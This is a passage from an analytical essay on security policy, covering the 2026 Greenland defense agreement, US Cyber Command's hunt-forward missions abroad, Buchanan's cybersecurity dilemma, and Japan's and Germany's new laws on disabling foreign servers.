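
Danish officials were baffled, since the 1951 agreement already let the United States send more forces, according to Fortune (2026). Denmark had also started spending more, announcing about 42 billion kroner (more than $6 billion) in 2025 for defense in the Arctic and North Atlantic. The governments of Denmark and Greenland were willing to discuss security but not sovereignty. The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said that they held the same position, according to AFP's *NATO chief cannot negotiate for Denmark on Greenland* (2026). Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, said that nobody could make a deal about the island without Greenland and Denmark, VOV World reported.

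Trump ruled out force in his Davos speech. He also dropped a threat of tariffs on European allies and said he had secured total and permanent access to Greenland, according to Reuters' *Trump touts ‘total access’ Greenland deal* (2026). American negotiators then sought to remove every limit on the US presence there, including the duty to consult, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026).

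Trump, Frederiksen and Nielsen signed an agreement in New York on September 22, 2026. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' text of it, *Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, reaffirms Danish sovereignty and recognizes the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. The United States may expand Pituffik and open defense areas at Narsarsuaq in the south and Mestersvig in the east, with details to be agreed. It may also propose other areas. If a joint committee can't agree on a proposal within 90 days, it goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers.

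That clause is open to dispute. Under it, the United States "may establish additional defense areas" and the parties will settle "implementation details" by mutual agreement. An American lawyer could read this as a right to a new base, with only the details left to negotiate, while a Danish lawyer could answer that a base can't exist until the parties have agreed on its location and size.

The agreement also bars non-NATO countries from setting up military installations in Greenland without the parties' consent, and it has no end date, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Folketing approves Greenland agreement with the US* (2026). If Greenland becomes independent, Denmark and Greenland must ensure that the new state stays in NATO and takes over Denmark's obligations. Washington also gets a say over sensitive foreign investments, according to Percival's *Trump secures Greenland military deal*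 (2026).

The text of the agreement gives Trump much less than "permanent control over security, and all other needs, in Greenland", which is how he described the result (CBS News, *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S*, 2026). Greenland's parliament approved it on November 3, though some opposition members had questions (CNA, *Greenland parliament ratifies security deal reached with Trump*, 2026). Denmark's parliament approved it by 109 votes to 0 on November 19. After that, the agreement needed only a formal diplomatic note to the United States before it could take effect (ABC News, *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US*, 2026).

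### Would ownership add any protection?

American ownership of Greenland would not extend the radar's range. More troops and interceptors might make the island safer, but the United States could have asked to send them under the 1951 agreement, and still can. It is less certain that it wants to. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *What Stands Out in the US-Greenland-Denmark Agreement* (2026), the Arctic specialist Rebecca Pincus doubts that the American presence will grow much soon. She notes that the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 does not contain the word "Arctic".

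Trump's legal point is weak, because the North Atlantic Treaty already commits the United States to treat an attack on Greenland as an attack on itself. As for his psychological point, it is hard to imagine a president ignoring the destruction of the Pituffik radar because Denmark owned the land. Such an attack would kill Americans and deprive the United States of some of its missile warning, possibly just before a nuclear strike.

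A better argument for owning Greenland is that host countries can change their minds. France made American forces leave in the 1960s, the Philippine Senate refused to renew a base agreement in 1991, and Niger expelled American troops in 2024. An independent Greenland might also end American access, whatever Denmark had promised on its behalf. Ownership would remove that risk and any need to consult a host government.

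But the United States can get most of that permanence without owning Greenland. The Council on Foreign Relations points to the American lease at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba, which can end only if both sides agree, and to Britain's bases in Cyprus, which are sovereign British territory. The Guantánamo lease has survived more than six decades of a hostile Cuban government that wants the land back. The Council also mentions the Panama Canal Zone as a possible model, but Panamanians resented the zone so much that the United States agreed in 1977 to give it up, and whoever governs Greenland will likewise need the cooperation of the people who live there.

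Niblett, in *Trump’s Greenland Ambition Is About U.S. Power, Not Alliances*, warned that coercing Denmark over Greenland would end the Atlantic alliance and jeopardize American bases elsewhere in Europe. Svendsen (2026), in *Trump’s Greenland Deal*, judges that the United States could have had most of the agreement's modest gains without coercion, and that the threats did lasting damage to relations with Europe. Pincus says a multinational force went to Greenland to prepare for a possible American invasion. The security dilemma had appeared within the alliance, as members took precautions against the United States, which was supposed to protect them.

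Those harms affect tracking because the United States can't own land everywhere it needs a sensor. The tariffs Trump threatened in January would have applied to Britain, which hosts another of the five warning radars and is due to host a deep-space site, and to Norway, which runs the radars at Vardø. If host countries expect that accepting a radar may lead to a demand for the land under it, they will find the next request for a site harder to grant.

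## American cyber defense on foreign networks

Before attackers break into an American computer network, they usually prepare in other countries. They build tools, rent or hijack servers to work from, and often use the tools on other victims first. A defender that watches only its own network misses these preparations. Since 2018, US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's operations on computer networks, has regularly looked for them abroad, sometimes at a foreign government's invitation and sometimes without asking.

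American cyber teams work on foreign networks to collect threat intelligence, which is knowledge of attackers' tools, infrastructure and plans that helps defenders recognize and block them. In The Record's *Q&A with Gen. Hartman*, Major General William Hartman, who led the part of Cyber Command that does most of this work, said that governments that threaten the United States often threaten their neighbors too, and attack them more aggressively. He said that if his staff find malware on a neighbor's network, they can pass it to an American security company whose products run on millions of computers.

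Such warnings lose their value once attackers change tools. Suppose a group plans to attack 50 victims, one a week, with the same tool. If investigators find the tool on the third victim and publish a warning two weeks later, security software could protect the last 45. But the attackers can read the warning too. If they have a new tool ready a month later, the warning blocks only about four attacks, though it also makes them spend that month on the new tool.

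Defenders can get some threat intelligence without entering a foreign network. Security companies collect it from customers around the world, who agree to this when they install the software. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, told the Senate that Cyber Command, which he heads, exchanges information with more than a hundred companies. He also said there is no substitute for surveillance under Section 702, a law that lets American agencies obtain foreigners' communications through companies in the United States.

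Section 702 lets the United States monitor foreigners from its own territory, because so much of the world's internet traffic passes through American companies. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan thinks this access probably makes the United States less dependent than other countries on breaking into foreign networks. A restrained actor without large internet companies would have to rely more on allies and hosts, or buy what it needs.

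### A hunt-forward mission in Ukraine

In late October 2021, Ukrainian officials noticed that Russian hackers they were tracking had begun changing their nicknames and leaving their usual chat rooms. George Dubynski, a deputy minister for digital affairs, went to Washington to ask for a hunt forward team, according to The Record's *Ukraine says joint mission with US derailed Moscow’s cyberattacks*. The two sides agreed in 30 days on which networks the Americans could search and how, a process that usually takes embassies and lawyers months.

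A small advance party arrived in Ukraine in early December. Normally it would have collected diagrams of the networks and gone home to plan. But Russia was massing 130,000 soldiers on the border, so the Marine Corps major in charge phoned for the rest of the team. Within two weeks about 40 Americans were there, according to the BBC's *Inside a US military cyber team's defence of Ukraine*. They flew in on commercial airlines in civilian clothes, carrying computers built to fit in overhead compartments.

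The Americans installed their equipment on three Ukrainian networks and worked alongside Ukrainian specialists. They established what normal activity looked like, then searched for known Russian malware and anything else that seemed unusual. A hunt forward team tells the host country what it found and recommends a fix, but the host country cleans up its own network.

In mid-January 2022, wipers, programs that erase a computer's disk, hit dozens of Ukrainian systems. They posed as ransomware, but victims had no way to pay to get their files back. The team began helping analyze the wipers and, with Ukraine's approval, sent samples to the United States for government agencies and companies to study. Dubynski recalled that the hunt turned up about 90 malware samples. The team left days before the invasion in February. Hartman said some members had phoned to ask him not to make them leave.

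In July 2022 U.S. Cyber Command published technical details, including 20 new ones, that companies could use to spot malware found on Ukrainian networks. The Security Service of Ukraine had discovered the malware in the preceding few months, according to Cyber Command's *Cyber National Mission Force discloses IOCs from Ukrainian networks* (2022). The mission's best-known public release therefore relied on findings that Ukrainians kept sharing after the Americans had left. By Hartman's count, the two sides have exchanged more than 6,000 such details.

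Hosts have reason to be wary of these missions. Hartman told the BBC that letting Americans install equipment on government networks is "a pretty scary proposition if you're a host nation". Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, had suggested that the United States spied on friendly countries. Some hosts sit beside the Americans and watch them work, and many ask them to keep the visit secret. Watching can reassure a host about what the Americans do during the visit, but not about what American agencies might later do with their knowledge of the network's weak points.

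### How the missions have grown

The first missions, in 2018, went to Ukraine, Montenegro and North Macedonia to look for malware that Russia might use against the American midterm elections. Rudd told the Senate in April 2026 that teams had since deployed more than a hundred times. The earlier figures in the table come from U.S. Cyber Command's *Cyber 101* and SecurityWeek's *US Cyber Force Assisted Foreign Governments 22 Times in 2023*.

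| | Missions | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| In 2020 | 11 | 9 |
| In 2023 | 22 | 17 |
| In 2025 | more than two dozen | not given |
| Total by May 2022 | 28 | not given |
| Total by late 2023 | 55 | 27 |
| Total by April 2026 | more than 100 | over 30 |

Almost half of the missions have taken place since late 2023, but the list of host countries has hardly grown, so most of the recent teams must have gone to countries that had already hosted one. Ukraine, for example, had hosted three teams before the 2021 mission. Repeat invitations are some evidence that hosts find the visits useful.

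The number of malware samples is less informative. Cyber Command reported publishing "more than 90" samples from 2018 through 2022, and its commander gave the same figure for 2023 alone. By 2024 the missions' public account on VirusTotal, a website for sharing malware, had posted nothing for almost two years, according to The Record's *As Cyber Command evolves, its novel malware alert system fades away*. Staff were still uploading samples there without public posts, and were sending more information directly to companies. This may well protect more computers, but outsiders have less information to check.

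### Acting without an invitation

Hunt forward is the part of a broader policy, called defend forward, that is carried out with the host country's consent. C4ISRNET's *Two years in, how has a new strategy changed cyber operations* (2019) describes the broader policy as working on foreign networks to prevent attacks. The earlier rules were so strict that, according to one senator, the Defense Department went five years without an offensive cyber operation. In 2018 the Trump administration made such operations easier to approve, and the department adopted defend forward.

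American cyber defense on foreign networks is based on a doctrine called persistent engagement, which Richard Harknett and a colleague at the Institute for Defense Analyses argued for in 2017. Deterrence depends on threatening a punishment severe enough to prevent attacks, but most hacking is too minor to make such a threat believable, and the damage from many small thefts adds up. The doctrine's supporters also point out that networks are always connected and software keeps changing, so new weaknesses keep appearing. *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, published in The National Interest, argues that a state is secure only if it keeps the initiative, anticipating how others will exploit its weaknesses while being able to exploit theirs.

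Around the 2018 midterms, Cyber Command acted without Russia's agreement against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts on social media. Cyber Command first let individual Russian operators know it was watching them, then disabled the company's networks, as Michael Martelle recounts.

Persistent engagement has no obvious stopping point, which a restrained actor should notice. The sterile-fly barrier could stop at the Darién Gap because the land narrows there. But rivals will always have new software with new weaknesses, so under the doctrine there is always a reason for another operation.

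The current American strategy, which the White House released on March 6, 2026, puts more emphasis on acting. In it, the administration promises to use the "full suite" of defensive and offensive operations and to defeat adversaries before they get into American networks, according to the law firm Skadden's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026). The administration also wants to give private companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026).

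It is debatable how much of the strategy is new. All six parts resemble earlier policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026), but Rudd told senators that the strategy gives cyber forces "additional operational latitude". Both can be true if the goals are unchanged but commanders have more freedom to pursue them.

Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions of all kinds in 2025, a quarter more than in 2024, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). Rudd did not explain what counts as a mission, but two dozen hunt forward visits would be about 0.3 percent of the total. The armed forces still ask for far more cyber operations than Cyber Command can supply, Otto (2026) reports in *Pentagon cyber chief*. The Army hopes AI will help and has planned a network-protection team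 made up entirely of AI agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

### Servers in allied countries

Attackers and propagandists often use servers in friendly countries because they want fast, reliable hosting. In 2016 Cyber Command launched Operation Glowing Symphony to delete the Islamic State's online propaganda, some of which was on commercial servers in allied countries.

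The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the plan had caused a heated argument in Washington. The heads of the CIA and the FBI wanted to tell the host governments first, because they relied on those governments' help against terrorism. Pentagon officials thought they didn't need to ask and worried about leaks. The United States notified about 15 countries and acted in five or six. According to military documents described by CyberScoop, vetting the targets was too "lengthy and difficult". Part of that delay came from the effort to avoid surprising allies.

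Governments disagree about whether such operations are legal. France declared in 2019 that another state violates its sovereignty by penetrating French computer systems without permission. The US Defense Department's chief lawyer said in 2020 that he saw no general rule of international law against operating on computers in another country without its consent. An American team that quietly deleted a terrorist group's files from a server in Paris could therefore consider the operation lawful while France considered it a violation of its sovereignty.

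The political scientist Max Smeets has suggested that NATO members agree in advance on when one may operate on networks in another's territory and how much notice it must give. Some operations that would otherwise lack the host country's consent would then have it. Countries that now want similar powers, including Japan and Germany, have an interest in settling this because other countries will also operate on networks in their territory.

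### Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma

To attack a power grid or an air defense system precisely, hackers have to learn how that particular system works. This can take a long time, so a government that wants the option in a crisis has to break in beforehand. In an operation called Nitro Zeus, American hackers entered Iran's air defense, transport and financial systems in case negotiations over its nuclear program failed, according to *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, Kello's (2017) review of Buchanan's book.

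Buchanan argues that even a government that only wants to defend itself has reason to break into foreign networks. His main example, from the Snowden documents, is a group of Chinese hackers who were attacking American networks and whom the NSA called BYZANTINE CANDOR. The agency's defenders asked its hackers to find out more about the group. The NSA hackers first got into the infrastructure that the Chinese group was working through and watched it operate. They then entered five of the computers from which the group launched its operations.

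They found out whom the group planned to target next, including White House officials and employees of defense contractors. Monitoring only American networks would not have revealed these plans. They also obtained the source code of the group's tools. The NSA could feed such information into automated systems that protect American networks, so the systems would recognize the group's next attempt.

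If the Chinese had discovered the Americans on those five computers, they could not have told whether the intruders meant only to read files or to destroy them later. A cautious government would assume the worst and might break into more American networks to find out what else was coming. The Americans would find those intrusions and reason the same way.

Buchanan compares entering foreign networks for defense to stationing soldiers in a rival's territory to watch for an attack. The soldiers might improve a country's defenses, but everyone would still call their presence an invasion. Governments tolerate spying more readily because they all do it. But an intruder in a power station's network may be able to switch the station off, which a spy satellite photographing it can't do.

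Jervis saw two ways to ease the security dilemma: defense that is easier than attack, and weapons that others can recognize as defensive. Buchanan doubts that either helps much on networks. Officials widely believe that attackers have the advantage, and often only the intruder's intention distinguishes a defensive intrusion from an offensive one. A government also can't easily show restraint by revealing what access it has, because the other side would shut it out. Kello adds that governments know their rivals have cyber weapons but not how powerful the weapons are, so they can't judge how much to fear them.

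BYZANTINE CANDOR is an imperfect example of the dilemma because the Chinese hackers were stealing secrets, not just trying to stay safe. The case shows convincingly that a defender can gain by breaking into foreign networks, but it doesn't show two peaceful governments frightening each other.

### Objections and remedies

Three scholars raised objections in a collection of reviews, *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018). Jon Lindsay accepts that states have reasons to keep breaking into each other's networks but doubts that this leads to war. In war games that Jacquelyn Schneider studied, American officials and officers avoided cyberattacks early in a crisis because such attacks seemed too provocative, and later preferred conventional weapons because those seemed more effective. Governments that have suffered serious intrusions have mostly responded with sanctions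 or covert measures, or not at all. Lindsay suggests that rivalry between spies may even help governments avoid more dangerous contests. Intruders also have reason not to do damage, since damage would expose access they could keep using to spy.

Buchanan replied that governments do sometimes misread intrusions. In 1998, American officials feared that break-ins at military networks were the prelude to a crippling attack by Saddam Hussein's hackers. The culprits were three teenagers and a 20-year-old. He worries that someone will make a similar mistake during a crisis. When he and Lindsay were writing, no state had answered a cyberattack with a military strike. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire, so the strike is weak evidence that hacking can start a war.

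Rebecca Slayton disputes the assumption that attackers have the advantage. She argues that the balance varies from case to case, and that a well-managed organization can defend itself more cheaply than a badly managed one. She adds that officials who say attackers are winning are often asking for a bigger budget. Buchanan agrees that the balance varies, but replies that the dilemma requires only that leaders believe attackers have the advantage.

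Nina Kollars thinks Buchanan pays too little attention to people who don't work for a state. In October 2016 a network of hijacked cameras and other household devices disrupted thousands of companies' websites, and a security journalist traced it to a feud over customers who played the video game Minecraft. A government that can't tell whether an intruder works for a rival state may hold back, or it may blame the wrong state, as American officials nearly did in 1998. If American companies start disrupting foreign networks, as the 2026 strategy envisages, other governments will have the same trouble telling who sent them.

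Buchanan's first remedy is better basic security at home. Most successful intrusions exploit flaws with known fixes, so this would keep out many attackers without alarming anyone, and AI may make it cheaper. He also recommends that the most capable states build trust with one another, and that governments make real sacrifices to show they mean no harm, for example by supporting strong encryption or by reporting newly discovered software flaws so that the maker can repair them.

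Reporting a flaw is a convincing signal because the government gives up a way into its rivals' computers. When Cyber Command publishes Russian malware, by contrast, Russia loses more than the United States does. These remedies are unusually attractive to an actor that has already decided not to attack foreign networks, because it loses little by reporting every flaw it finds. But the NSA could not have learned from them whom the Chinese hackers meant to target next.

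### Do forward operations reduce attacks?

Forward operations have helped in particular cases. The BBC reports that on one mission, an American found malware in a European country and then discovered the same malware at a US government agency. NSA files leaked by Snowden describe how the NSA foresaw and blocked an attempt by Chinese hackers against four senior military leaders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The NSA wrote these files for internal readers, so it had less reason to exaggerate than in a press release. But the warning may have come from monitoring internet traffic rather than from breaking into a network.

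The SolarWinds case is more mixed. Russian intelligence officers hid malware in updates from SolarWinds, an American software company, and used it to get into government agencies and businesses. FireEye, an American security firm, discovered this in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network. By then Cyber Command had been defending forward for two years. The discovery at home made a later foreign mission possible. Cyber Command obtained a copy of an infected server from a US agency, practiced on it, and recognized the same intruders on a network in Europe. The host removed them, and the Americans watched them try and fail to get back in.

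In Ukraine, the January wipers did not hit any of the three networks that the Americans were monitoring. Hartman was careful not to claim credit. If the wipers had hit one in ten comparable networks at random, there would have been a 73 percent chance that all three escaped. The attackers didn't choose their targets at random, and Ukraine may already have defended those three networks better than most.

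Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, went further than Hartman, saying the mission had derailed many Russian attacks. He was in a position to know, though he had reason to praise an ally. But Ukraine had spent years strengthening its networks, and many companies and other agencies were also helping, as the Wilson Center points out. Russia may also have held back because it expected to govern the country within days. The mission probably helped, but nobody outside the American and Ukrainian governments can say how much.

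It is harder still to tell whether the overall policy reduces attacks on the United States. Analysts interviewed for C4ISRNET's *Cyber Command changed its approach. Is the difference noticeable* (2019) lacked the evidence to credit Cyber Command with changes in attackers' behavior. Seven years later, Rudd was still describing Chinese efforts to infiltrate American infrastructure and criminals who kept finding new victims, but attacks might have been worse without the policy. The number of recorded attacks could also rise because defenders are catching more of them, or fall because attackers are hiding better.

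The public also sees a biased sample of cases. Hartman said he knew of attacks that his force had stopped but could not discuss them. Cyber Command has equal reason to keep quiet about missions that found nothing, and about operations that led a rival to retaliate. Senators can ask about these in closed hearings, but a former member of the force told The Record that those hearings should not be the force's only real accountability.

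Cyber Command has not published what a hunt forward mission costs, so it is hard to judge whether the money would do more good at home. *Trump's Cyber Strategy* (Fattahi, 2026) reports that the new strategy came amid deep cuts to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency helps protect civilian networks inside the United States, including from malware that the military finds abroad.

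## Japan's and Germany's move to act against foreign servers

After 1945, Japan and Germany accepted limits on their power that the United States never accepted, yet both have decided that their officials may break into computers abroad and switch them off. Japan's police and armed forces gained that power on October 1, 2026. Six weeks later, Germany's lower house voted to give a similar power to the country's foreign intelligence service. If cyber threats force restrained actors to operate beyond their own territory, these two countries should be examples.

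Both governments call the policy active cyber defense. The term's meaning varies by country, but it covers measures beyond guarding one's own systems, up to entering and disabling an attacker's computers. Disabling computers is the most controversial measure, because many of the machines belong to owners in countries that have no dispute with Japan or Germany.

### Japan's constitution and the laws of 2025

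Article 9 of Japan's constitution restricts what Japan may do to other countries. In it, Japan renounces war and the use of force to settle international disputes, and promises never to maintain armed forces. Successive governments have read the article as allowing the minimum force needed for self-defense, and Japan maintains its Self-Defense Forces on that basis. Article 21, which mainly protects people in Japan from their own government, guarantees free speech and forbids the state to violate the secrecy of any means of communication.

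For years Japan stayed within both limits by doing little more than guarding Japanese networks. *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense*, an analysis on Nippon.com, compares this to siege warfare, in which the defenders have to wait for an attack. In its National Security Strategy of December 2022, the government promised to bring Japan's cyber defenses level with those of leading Western countries and to stop serious cyberattacks before they did damage, even those that fell short of an armed attack. In 2023 intruders got into the network of Japan's space agency, and ransomware halted container traffic at the port of Nagoya.

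Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) describes two statutes that the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed on May 16, 2025. Act 42 requires critical infrastructure operators to report attacks, lets the government analyze communications data and creates an independent oversight commission. Act 43 amends older laws, including those on the police and the Self-Defense Forces, to let officers access and disable computers used in attacks.

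Japan's legislators made acting against foreign servers mainly a police power. A Japanese officer may already disarm someone waving a knife, or enter a house because someone inside is screaming, without a warrant. The web developer Jxck (2026) explains in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか* that the new law extends this emergency power to computers. Treating the operation as police work distances it from Article 9, because policing isn't war. But the comparison has an important weakness, because the house is in Japan, where the police have authority, and the server may be in Brazil, where they have none.

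On the day the power took effect, a senior government figure told テレ朝NEWS that it was comparable, in cyberspace, to the ability to strike enemy bases (*「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始*, 2026). Japan had decided in the same 2022 strategy to acquire missiles for that purpose.

### Who may disable a server

In Japan, specially trained police officers handle most cases, even when the server is abroad. If a foreign state seems to be behind an unusually sophisticated attack, the prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to act jointly with the police, even in peacetime. The oversight commission must approve an operation beforehand, but in an emergency officers can act first and notify it afterwards. When the server appears to be abroad, the police must also consult the foreign minister in advance. They don't need a court warrant or the owner's permission.

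Once inside, officers can delete malicious software or disable a relay server. According to the Nippon.com analysis, they could also flood an attacker's server with so many requests that it stops working. Japan may not have enough people to do this often. According to the same analysis, the country is short tens of thousands of cybersecurity staff for national security work alone.

The power to analyze communications data does not have to begin until November 23, 2027, so for almost 14 months officials can disable foreign servers without the main tool the law provides for finding them. Until then, they depend on security firms, allies and reports from Japanese companies. Japan has relied on allies for this before. The Record's *Japan enacts new Active Cyberdefense Law allowing for offensive cyber operations* cites press reports that in 2020 the US National Security Agency discovered Chinese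 military hackers inside Japan's defense networks.

When the analysis begins, the government will be able to collect data such as addresses and transmission times without users' consent, but not the content of messages. It may collect this data only from traffic that enters, leaves or passes through Japan, so an attacker could avoid some of the monitoring by renting a server in Tokyo. Some members of the ruling parties already want to end the exemption for domestic traffic, according to Jxck.

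### What the 99.4 percent figure measures

The government has defended the exemption for domestic traffic by saying that most attacks on Japan come from abroad. The figure usually cited, which Recorded Future attributes to Japanese agencies, is that 99.4 percent of the attack packets (small units of data sent over the internet) they observed came from foreign addresses. The number of these packets rose from 63.2 billion in 2015 to 686.2 billion in 2024.

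Those totals match the ones published by Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body. The institute watches blocks of unused internet addresses, where no ordinary traffic should arrive. Recorded Future converts the 2024 total into one attempted attack per address every 13 seconds. That is about 2.4 million packets per address a year, which means the institute was watching roughly 280,000 addresses.

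"Attempted attack" is too strong a term for most of this traffic. Much of it is automated probes that check for a way in, and a good deal comes from researchers and companies that survey the internet for harmless reasons. Each packet also counts equally, whether it comes from a bored teenager or from a spy preparing to shut down a power station.

The percentage is also less striking than it looks. Japan has about 5 percent of the world's IPv4 addresses, the older and still most common type of internet address. If the packets came from addresses picked at random, about 95 percent would be foreign.

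An address identifies only the computer that sent the packet, or the last one in a chain, so it also doesn't reveal where the attacker is. Someone in Osaka can rent a server in the Netherlands, and a Russian intelligence officer can hijack a router in Brazil. In attacks that work without a reply, the sender can put a false return address on the packet.

The 99.4 percent figure supports the claim that most of the computers Japan might want to block or disable are outside its territory. This supports the premise that some threats can be stopped only by acting abroad. It doesn't show that 99.4 percent of the attackers are foreign, or that the countries hosting the machines have done anything wrong. If attackers use more relay servers, more of the foreign addresses will belong to people who don't know their computers are being used in attacks.

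### The GMO breach

The first public test came within a month. GMO Internet Group, a large Japanese internet company, rents out servers on which traders run automated currency-trading programs. Intruders installed malware on some of these servers and may have collected the traders' logins. The attack may have affected up to 26,739 servers, Stan (2026) reports in *GMO asks Japan to use new cyber defence powers after hack*. From October 21, customers noticed trades they had not made. The attackers demanded money and threatened to keep trading through accounts at more than 70 brokers in Japan and abroad.

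On October 24 GMO refused to pay and asked the Japanese government to trace, block and neutralize the attackers' infrastructure. The company said this would be the first use of the new power. Some commentators objected that GMO is not on the government's list of critical infrastructure operators. That list determines who must report attacks, but the police may act to prevent serious harm to life, body or property whether or not the victim is on it. Jxck objects more persuasively that the law has no procedure for requesting such an operation, so a victim can report an attack but can't dictate how the police respond.

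GMO also had a defense available at home that it was slow to use. Its own security staff had pointed out the weakness before the attack, according to *GMO熊谷代表「社内ホワイトハッカーが事前に指摘」も対策遅れ* (岡田, 2026). The company said it had moved cautiously because it was weighing the effect on its service and other priorities. Critics on social media accused it, with some justification, of shifting the blame to the state, though a company's negligence doesn't make the attackers less dangerous to its customers.

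After GMO refused to pay, the attackers published a customer's personal details on a website. The site was down by about 4 a.m. on October 28, after GMO had worked with other companies, according to Jiji Press's *Japan's GMO Internet Confirms Attacker Site Taken Down* (2026). If those companies included the site's host or the firm that registered its domain name, as they often do in such cases, taking the site down did not require breaking into a server. A hosting company can remove a customer who violates its terms, and the government of the country where it operates usually has no reason to object.

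The next day Jiji reported that the communications ministry had asked carriers to cut off access to a website it believed was behind the attack. On November 6 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government announced an emergency package worth 10 billion yen, about $63 million. ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026) reports that the package includes improving the ability to get into hackers' servers. Most of the other measures are domestic, such as a "cyber rescue team" to help companies after an attack and a group of experts who will use AI to look for weak points in networks.

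GMO kept pressing for action abroad. On November 27, it proposed that Japan block the foreign sources of attacks and said it would give away protective software, according to 日本時事新聞's *GMO「サイバー・イージス構想」発表* (2026). It also opened a public dashboard of the attacks it observes.

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported Japan using its new power against GMO's attackers or anyone else. This is only weak evidence that Japan hasn't used it, because the government does not plan to announce such operations. The oversight commission must report to the Diet every year, so the number of approvals may eventually become public.

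### Blocking at home or acting abroad

To block a website, a carrier has to check which sites all its customers are trying to visit. Jiji Press notes in *Japan Govt Seeks Website Block after GMO Cyberattack* (2026) that this could infringe the secrecy of communications under Article 21 of Japan's constitution. The carriers did not disclose whether they had complied with the government's request.

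Japan has had this argument before, over blocking websites. Since 2011 its carriers have blocked images of child sexual abuse, on the theory that criminal law excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it averts a present danger. In 2018 the government also encouraged them to block three manga piracy websites. Lawyers objected that lost sales were not that kind of danger, a customer sued one of the carriers, and the government's advisers failed to agree on a blocking law.

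Disabling the server abroad would spare Japanese customers this inspection, but it would move the burden to another country, where the server's owner may be innocent and has no vote in Japan. A government that worries mainly about its own citizens' rights will tend to prefer action abroad, even if a restrained actor ought to prefer action at home.

Neither method would have done much for GMO's customers, because the attackers would still have had the stolen logins. Blocking a site stops people in Japan from visiting it, and disabling a server stops attackers from using that machine. To protect the accounts, brokers had to end open sessions and customers had to change their passwords. GMO asked major brokers to cut off access from its service.

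A takedown helps until the attackers recover. Suppose they rely on one server, officials need D days to find and disable each new one, and the attackers need R days to replace it. The attackers are then offline R/(D + R) of the time.

| Time to find and disable a server | Time to replace it | Share of time offline |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1 day | 7% |
| 14 days | 14 days | 50% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 50% |
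| 1 day | 14 days | 93% |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 4% |

The last row is the worrying one if AI agents can set up new servers faster than people can. Attackers who keep several servers ready would lose even less time. Yuichiro Tamaki, who leads the opposition Democratic Party for the People, wants to revise Japan's law. He said in October that the country's system might already be obsolete because attackers can use AI without restrictions, according to 日本時事新聞's *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起* (2026).

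If attackers recover faster from takedowns, officials will want to act faster too, and prior approval is an obvious step to cut. Japan's law already has an exception for emergencies, which could become the normal procedure. Faster recovery would also be a reason to doubt that takedowns are worth doing, since Japan would be breaking into more foreign computers and getting less protection from each.

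### Germany's postwar limits

Germany's limits come from its experience of secret police. The Gestapo combined secret surveillance with the power to arrest people, so after the war West Germany had intelligence services collect information and police act on it. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, later gave Germans another reason to value this separation. The separation applies to both the domestic intelligence service, the BfV, and the foreign one, the BND.

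In May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that German authorities must respect the basic rights in the German constitution even when they act against foreigners outside Germany. Foreign journalists and Reporters Without Borders, with help from the civil rights group GFF, had challenged a law that let the BND collect foreigners' communications abroad. The court struck down the law and gave parliament until the end of 2021 to replace it.

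The court allowed surveillance abroad, accepting that Germany has a strong interest in foreign intelligence, but asked for clear purposes, protection for journalists and lawyers, and independent oversight. These protections go well beyond what most countries offer. American courts, for example, have generally not extended the US constitution's protection against searches to foreigners abroad. Under the ruling, a foreigner whose server the BND disables may in principle have a claim under German law, though people can't easily challenge a secret operation.

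Two later rulings prompted the current reform. In 2022 the court struck down much of Bavaria's intelligence law because the more intrusive methods needed stricter conditions. In October 2024 it ruled on the BND's monitoring of traffic between Germany and other countries for signs of cyberattacks. The court accepted the aim but found the safeguards inadequate, and required better ones by December 31, 2026.

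### The German laws of 2026

Germany has split its new powers between two laws, one for the police and one for the intelligence services. The first gives the federal cybersecurity agency, the federal criminal police and the federal police a mandate for active cyber defense. The Bundestag, the lower house, passed this law on November 12, 2026. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, approved it on November 20, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026).

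Daniela Ludwig, a junior interior minister, argued that prevention alone is no longer enough because AI makes weaknesses easier to find and exploit, as Schebitz (2026) reports in *Aktive Cyberabwehr*. Bitkom, an industry association, estimates that cyberattacks cost German businesses between 160 and 206 billion euros in a year. Attackers had also recently shut down supermarket freezers in several European countries, forcing shops to throw away tons of thawed food.

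The cabinet approved the second law, the intelligence reform, on August 12. Nina Warken, who runs the chancellor's office and oversees the BND, said the service could disable the servers of state-backed hackers. She also said it could slip faulty parts into deliveries and sabotage drone factories or chemical weapons laboratories through their computers. The Record's *Germany moves to give spy agencies hacking and sabotage powers* describes the conditions in the cabinet's bill:

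- The BND's president must formally declare that a named foreign power is persistently and systematically threatening German interests. The declaration expires after 12 months, with a review every six.
- Operations must target the responsible state rather than individuals.
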